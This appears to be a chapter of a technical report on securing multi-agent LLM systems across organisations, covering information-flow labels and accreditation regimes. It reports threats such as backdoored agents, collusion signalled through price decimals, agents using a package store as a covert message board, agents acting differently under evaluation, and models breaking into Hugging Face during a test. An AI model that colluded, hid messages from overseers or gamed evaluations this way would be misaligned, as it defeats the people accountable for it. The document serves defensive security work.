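Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, list what can go wrong when agents cooperate without a common authority. Their examples are hypothetical, and they did not measure how often such failures occur.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Teams that form during the work | an agent with a hidden backdoor joins a group that has not vetted it |
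| Collusion | a buyer's agent signals another firm's agent by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 |
| Conflicting goals | a drug company's agent poses as a medical director to promote its owner's products |
| Shared training | one firm's corrupted training data weakens another firm's content filter |
| Lost provenance | a trading agent acts on a falsified forecast, and no single log shows where it came from |
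| Rules that lose their context | two harmless answers from different agents together reveal one person's salary |
| Secrecy against integrity | a patient alters a prescription that agents produced in encrypted form, and the pharmacy cannot tell |

The controls already described partly solve some of these problems. The machine-parts company's quote format accepts only whole euros, which would remove the signal in the decimals. The false medical director would fail an identity check if the hospital knew which key to expect. Lost provenance and lost rules are harder to solve because each owner controls only part of the path.

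After a theft, the company's log would show that the account number came from the supplier's agent. Only the supplier's log would show the email that led the agent to send it, and the supplier may be unable or unwilling to share that log. Ko and colleagues add that once a model has processed text from several sources, nothing in its internal state reliably identifies which source led to a decision. The low-water-mark policy avoids this problem within one company by labelling the model's whole output, but between companies it depends on the supplier passing on its labels honestly.

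Ko and colleagues suggest that each agent hide a pattern in its choice of words, so that investigators can later tell which agent wrote a message. They acknowledge that the pattern would have to survive rewording by other agents and deliberate attempts to remove it. Even if it did, investigators would trace the quote to the supplier's agent and would not discover the thief's email.

In the salary example, an outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Neither answer breaks a rule by itself, but together they reveal that person's salary. Ko and colleagues propose a filter for each organisation that checks whole conversations instead of single messages. They concede that leaks remain possible when the answers come from different organisations, since each filter has access only to its own organisation's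 conversations.

A rule can also be lost when data passes to another owner's agent. Suppose the supplier gives the company a confidential price, and Planner sends the order's value to a transport firm's agent to arrange insurance. The transport firm never promised the supplier anything, and its agent has no reason to keep the price from the supplier's competitors.

### Labels with owners

Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov designed a kind of label for this situation in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997). Each party with an interest in the data attaches its own policy, which names the party as owner and lists who else may read the data. A reader needs the permission of every owner. If owner o permits the readers Rₒ, the people who may read data with label L are

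readers(L) = ⋂ₒ ({o} ∪ Rₒ)

Data computed from several sources carries all their policies. An owner may relax its own policy at any time but cannot touch anyone else's.

In the purchasing example, the supplier lets only the company read its quote, and the company lets nobody else read its highest acceptable price. Planner uses both to write a counter-offer.

| Step | Supplier's policy permits | Company's policy permits | Who may read the counter-offer |
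|---|---|---|---|
| Planner writes the counter-offer | the company | nobody else | the company |
| The company releases it to the supplier | the company | the supplier | both |
| The company tries to add the transport firm | the company | the supplier and the transport firm | still only the company and the supplier |

The last row preserves the rule that the insurance request would have broken. The labels in Fides can also block the transport firm, but they store only the final list of readers. Once the software has combined two lists, the result doesn't show whose consent would lift a restriction. The source list in SEP-1913 records where data came from, but not what each source allows.

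The same approach works for integrity. An owner vouches for who has influenced a piece of data, and that statement counts only with those who trust the owner. The supplier could vouch for its account number, and the company could still disregard this until an employee had confirmed the number by phone.

Myers and Liskov's model lets each party set its own policy, but each still depends on the others' software to enforce it. Once the quote is on the company's computers, the supplier cannot stop a badly configured Planner from forwarding it. A signed label would prove what the supplier demanded, but not that the company complied. No compiler can check Planner's model, so the company would have to attach every owner's policy to everything the model writes after reading the quote, and the supplier would need some reason to believe that the company does this.

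## Accreditation: approving a connection before it is used

A supplier that sends the company a confidential quote cannot inspect the software meant to protect the quote. Owners of government networks have the same problem when they connect their networks to one another, so they have independent testers examine the connection. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This formal decision is called accreditation, although American military documents usually call it authorisation.

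### From a stated need to a working connection

The US process comes from Department of Defense Instruction 8540.01, *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015). Adam (2024) explains how the department applies it in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*.

Suppose military planners on a secret network need weather reports from an unclassified one. They start by telling their service's cross-domain support office what information they need, in what form and why. The office may find they can manage without a connection. If they need one, they should use a shared service the department already runs. If none is suitable, they can consider equipment already in use elsewhere, a product from an approved list, or a modified version of one. They may develop something new only if none of these will do. A technical board compares the options and a working group makes the choice.

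Every product on the approved list has passed a laboratory assessment, and its sponsor has confirmed that there is money to maintain it. The department moves a product to a "sunset list" when a newer version replaces it, its makers stop supporting its parts, or someone finds a serious security problem. A unit that wants to keep using a product on the sunset list must request an exception and present a plan to replace it.

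The security requirements come from a programme called Raise the Bar. According to the National Security Agency's (NSA's) *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme is meant to cover all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information or are sold for export. An office at the NSA maintains the requirements and, Adam notes, updates them every year to cover new threats and newly found flaws. The office distributes the detailed documents over government networks, so most companies that build agents cannot simply adopt them.

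A certified laboratory tests the product away from any live network. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. For a later version, the testers can often test only what has changed. The NSA also carries out or supervises penetration tests, in which specialists try to defeat the product's protections. If the planners chose a listed product in the form the laboratory tested, they can reuse these results. Otherwise they must deal with every high-risk finding before testing moves to their own site.

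The site test needs a working link, so the department issues a temporary authorisation for it. Assessors check that staff have configured the device correctly and that the systems around it provide the protection it relies on. They may also bring in a red team, a group that plays the attacker.

The official responsible for the planners' network then decides whether the system may operate. After that, a department-wide risk committee, or the working group on its behalf, decides whether information may cross between the two networks. That body considers the risk to the rest of the department, which a local official who wants the weather reports might underestimate.

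An authorisation lasts at most three years. Every year, the local official must confirm that the planners still need the connection and that its security is still acceptable, which Adam calls annual re-accreditation. Inspectors visit at least once every three years. Staff need approval before they change the device. If anyone finds it running without approval or in the wrong configuration, they must tell the chain of command immediately so commanders can decide whether to disconnect it.

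Adam estimates that a whole development programme for a new cross-domain solution takes at least 2 to 5 years and costs millions of dollars. Buying a listed product is usually much faster, but the first guard for agents' free-text messages would probably count as a new build. For an urgent mission, the working group's chair can approve a temporary connection within 24 to 48 hours.

### How Britain and Australia differ

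The UK's approach to approving products is called principles-based assurance. In *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, Duncan A describes how the NCSC turns each of its security principles into claims that an ideal product would satisfy. A manufacturer adapts these claims to its own product. For example, the maker of a checker for quotes might claim that the checker rejects every message with an unlisted field. Assessors then collect evidence for and against each claim.

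If the evidence contradicts a claim or supports only part of it, the assessment lists a risk for the buyer to manage. It does not pass or fail the product. Manufacturers can assess their own products or have an approved facility check the evidence. In the second case the NCSC issues a certificate, but it confirms only that the assessors followed the proper process, so a product with several unmanaged risks could in principle have one.

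Buyers therefore have to read and understand the statement. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a policy report on the scheme, recommended that the NCSC keep a team that specialises in communicating such results.

The NCSC announced a national network of test facilities in May 2025, according to WiredGov's *NCSC announce new measures to boost confidence in cyber resilience* (2025). NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* says the facilities test against a "commodity threat", roughly attackers who use widely available methods. The NCSC's guidance on cross-domain architecture assumes more capable attackers, who can find or buy attacks on unknown flaws and combine several of them. A certificate from the standard test would therefore be weak evidence that a product is safe at a cross-domain boundary.

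The NCSC also has 13 older principles for cross-domain products, covering topics such as attacks hidden in content, unauthorised export and patching. UKAuthority reports that assessors should measure a product against each principle for a specific use. The 2026 guidance replaced these principles for new architectures, but Digital Watch reports that they will remain part of principles-based assurance in the medium term.

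The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reviewing a system's design against a list of likely threats, testing the system, fixing any problems found, and then formally accepting the remaining risk. The system's owner and an authorising officer manage this process, and the owner repeats it after a serious incident, a new threat, a relevant change to the design or policy, or evidence that a control works less well than planned.

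This acceptance does not automatically carry over to another use, even if the equipment is identical. A new use may also make the original one less secure. Suppose the machine-parts company accepts the risk of receiving quotes through a four-field checker. If it later adds a field for bank details, a false value could redirect a payment, so the company would need a new assessment even if the checker's code had not changed.

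The US rules on copying an approved system follow a similar idea. One authorisation can cover several copies only if they have the same mission, hardware, software, settings, data types, filters and classification levels, and operate in a matching risk environment. The owner must track every copy, and the working group sets the maximum number. But the department allows units to reuse test results, so a product in a new location needs testing only for what the new surroundings affect.

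### What an approval covers, and whether agents fit

An American or Australian approval covers a specified flow of data, a fixed configuration and tested components, and someone has to accept the remaining risk. Under the British scheme, the buyer has to decide whether to accept that risk. Agents make it harder to specify the flow, fix the configuration, test the components and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

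Adam's checklist for new projects includes whether they have specifications for their data formats. The machine-parts company could supply one for four-field quotes. For free text, the specification would be "any text", so testers could not use it to tell an acceptable message from a dangerous one. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that more complex data makes it harder to be confident in a system's checks, and considers limiting the permitted data types an important part of the specification.

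An approval must also state who may send data to whom, but agents can choose new recipients as they work. Fixed rules outside the model, such as MAS-Guard's list of permitted routes, can solve this part of the problem.

A configuration is hard to keep fixed because models change so fast. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks that autumn. A company using a hosted model does not have to adopt each new release, but the provider may withdraw the old one. The company could avoid this by running a fixed copy on its own computers, but it would miss any improvements in newer models, and attackers would have longer to study the old one.

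Cross-domain equipment changes too, and Adam says it needs regular patches for as long as it is in use. Laboratories can manage these changes because engineers can usually identify which functions a patch affects and retest those. But a new AI model may respond differently to any message, so testers cannot safely assume that any old results still hold, and each new model would need a full assessment.

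An agent's configuration can also change while the model stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against configuring a cross-domain component while it is operating, but an agent that edits its own standing instructions is configuring itself as it runs. The attacks in *AgentWorm* used a file of such editable instructions. Two copies of Planner with different saved notes would not count as identical under the US rules, and a Planner that creates sub-agents as needed has no fixed number of copies. The company could start every agent from one approved template with an empty memory, but the agents would then lose what they had learned from earlier tasks.

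Testing the model itself provides only limited evidence because testers can only sample its behaviour. Suppose the model obeys an injected instruction with probability p in each test. The chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p tests without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests. Computers can run that many, but the result holds only for messages like those in the tests, and a thief can write something different.

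The joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners describes two further problems: an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, and it may change its behaviour during an evaluation. The guidance recommends taking many samples and varying the timing, the tools and the presence of other agents. Such testing would give better evidence about ordinary use, but it cannot cover every message an attacker might write.

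Laboratories cannot test a conventional guard or a large language model on every input. They can read a guard's rules, work out why it accepted a message and usually expect the same result next time, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model.

The last part of an approval is having someone accept the risk, which seems easy to copy. NCSC's *Secure connectivity for operational technology*, which covers industrial equipment, asks organisations to name a senior risk owner for each new connection and to set limits on acceptable risk in the business case, so that later decisions can be checked against them. Advice published by New Business recommends that, before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations decide who can stop it and give that person the authority and incentive to step in.

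The risk owner also needs to understand the risk. Knowing that Planner resisted 98% of test attacks is not enough, because the figure depends on which attacks were used and doesn't show what happens when one succeeds. The joint guidance adds that when several agents share a task, separate logs and long chains of decisions can make it hard to tell which component caused an error.

The company and its supplier also have no common authority over them, whereas the US Defense Department can order any of its units to disconnect a dangerous link. The company can cut off the supplier's agent, but it cannot make the supplier test that agent, limit changes to it or disconnect it from anyone else. Each side can accept only its own risk, unless a contract gives it further rights.

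### Approving the software around the model

These objections mainly apply to approving the model. The company could instead assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and seek approval only for the ordinary software that limits what this output can do. Engineers already treat the converter this way in "transform and verify".

Assessing small parts more rigorously than the whole has official precedent. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a complete cross-domain solution is unlikely to go through its most demanding evaluation programme, but it encourages organisations to use evaluated components such as data diodes. The joint guidance, as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, is similarly cautious about agents. It advises organisations to assume, until standards and tests mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly,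 and to put containing the risk ahead of efficiency.

Testers could replace Planner with a program that sends any message or tool call they choose. They would not have to find a prompt that fools the model, because the program stands in for a model that has already been fooled. The results would also remain valid when the company switched to a new model, provided the surrounding software, tools and permissions stayed the same. This removes most of the difficulty with rapid model releases.

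The British method of testing claims suits this approach. The company might need evidence for at least four.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's tool pays only accounts in the supplier register | a review of the code, and hostile calls sent straight to the tool | a payment to any other account |
| No agent can change the register | a check of every login and tool that can write to it | a shared password or an unlisted tool |
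| Planner has no unlisted way to move money or send data | a search of the installed system and a record of its network traffic | a connection missing from the design |
| Outside text keeps its label everywhere | a proof, or tests that follow marked text through every tool and memory store | the same text reappearing with a company label |

The first claim needs the least evidence because the payment tool is small. A format checker is also easy to examine. If each check takes a millisecond, testers could run all 2,920,000 valid four-field quotes through it in less than an hour. But the number of invalid messages is unlimited, so testers would also need to review the checker's code or prove that it rejects every invalid message.

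The fourth claim takes more work, because even Garby and colleagues' proofs for LLMbda assume that the initial labels are correct. The company would still need to check the code that assigns labels to email, files and tool results.

The third claim depends on the installed system, so a laboratory test is not enough. Testing one agent's software alone might not have revealed the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. A site test could look for services that several agents can reach.

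The tests also need to be independent, because a developer who overlooked a connection when designing the system may overlook it again when testing. The joint guidance recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with special privileges, and the US process gives the NSA a role in penetration testing.

With this evidence, the risk owner can set a limit on losses without predicting what Planner will do. Suppose the payment tool allows at most 20 payments a day, each up to 5,000 euros and only to registered accounts. An attacker who takes complete control of Planner can then misdirect at most 100,000 euros a day, all of it to suppliers the company already knows. The company might recover much of that, and could lower the limit if the risk still seemed too high.

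The approved software would still not prevent every harm. Planner could order the wrong parts or accept a bad offer. It could reveal the highest acceptable price through its choice of permitted values, or write a misleading explanation for the employee who approves exceptions. The payment tool would pay a thief if an employee had entered the thief's account in the register. The tests would not measure how well Planner does its ordinary work.

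The approach works best when the agent has few permitted actions. If an agent can write free text to customers or run its own programs, assuming it is compromised means assuming an attacker can send any message or run any program within its permissions. The possible harm may then be too great for anyone to accept. Payer could therefore qualify for approval much more easily than a version of Planner that negotiates in prose.

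Connections that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. The US instruction restricts "cascading", in which information moves down through more security levels than a system's accreditation covers. An isolated device must enforce the rules at each transfer. At the machine-parts company, one approval might cover Reader's reports to Planner and another might cover Planner's replies to the supplier. With both connections in place, an outsider's email could cause a private file to leave the company. Whoever approves a new link therefore also has to examine the routes it completes.

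### What official bodies ask of agent systems

The joint guidance is the most detailed official advice on agents so far. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released it with its partners on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). Besides keeping agents to low-risk tasks, it recommends several steps that resemble accreditation:

- Before deployment, developers should list likely threats and test agents in a closed environment, including with red teams.
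- Operators should start with little access and autonomy and increase them only after further evaluation.
- Software should check permissions at every action, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date.
- Organisations should keep registers of approved agents and tools, and be able to return to an earlier version that worked safely.
- Their policies should state who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

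These steps would give a company much of the evidence an accreditor would want. But the guidance is advice, and a company that follows it gets no certificate. The company chooses its own tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The agencies acknowledge that standards for agents are immature and that security tools for them have gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate urged care again in July 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

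NIST is working on something closer to a list of requirements, called a control overlay. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. Cross-domain solutions already have one, which Adam dates to February 2023. An overlay for agents could give assessors a similar starting point, so each organisation would not have to write its own list.

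In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing separate control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposed use cases. The only detailed draft on the project's page was a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that make forecasts or classifications. NIST had renamed the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

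Even a finished overlay would only specify which controls an agent system needs. Someone would still have to test the system and accept the risk. Federal agencies already have officials who do this for their own systems, but a private company that uses the overlay would have to find its own assessor.

The British test facilities come closest to offering independent approval to private companies. The NCSC says they can assess any technology connected to the internet or another less trusted system, which could include a payment tool or a gateway for agents. The NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) also lets developers reuse evidence from an earlier assessment of how they build software, so a second product would need less work. But the facilities test individual products against common attacks, so the machine-parts company would still have to assess how Reader,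 Planner and Payer work together and name the person who accepts the risk of connecting them.
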